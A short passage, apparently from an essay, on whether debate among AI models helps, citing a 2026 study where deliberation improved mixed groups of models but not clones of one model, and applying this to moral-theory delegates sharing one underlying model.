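The benefit of debate may also depend on having different models. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, had groups of models deliberate on four tasks, including reviewing scientific papers and forecasting sports results. Deliberation helped mixed groups but not groups of clones of one model. Delegates with different moral theories are not exact clones, so they might do better. But if they all run on one model and it gets the facts of a family quarrel wrong, they may all debate from the same mistaken account.
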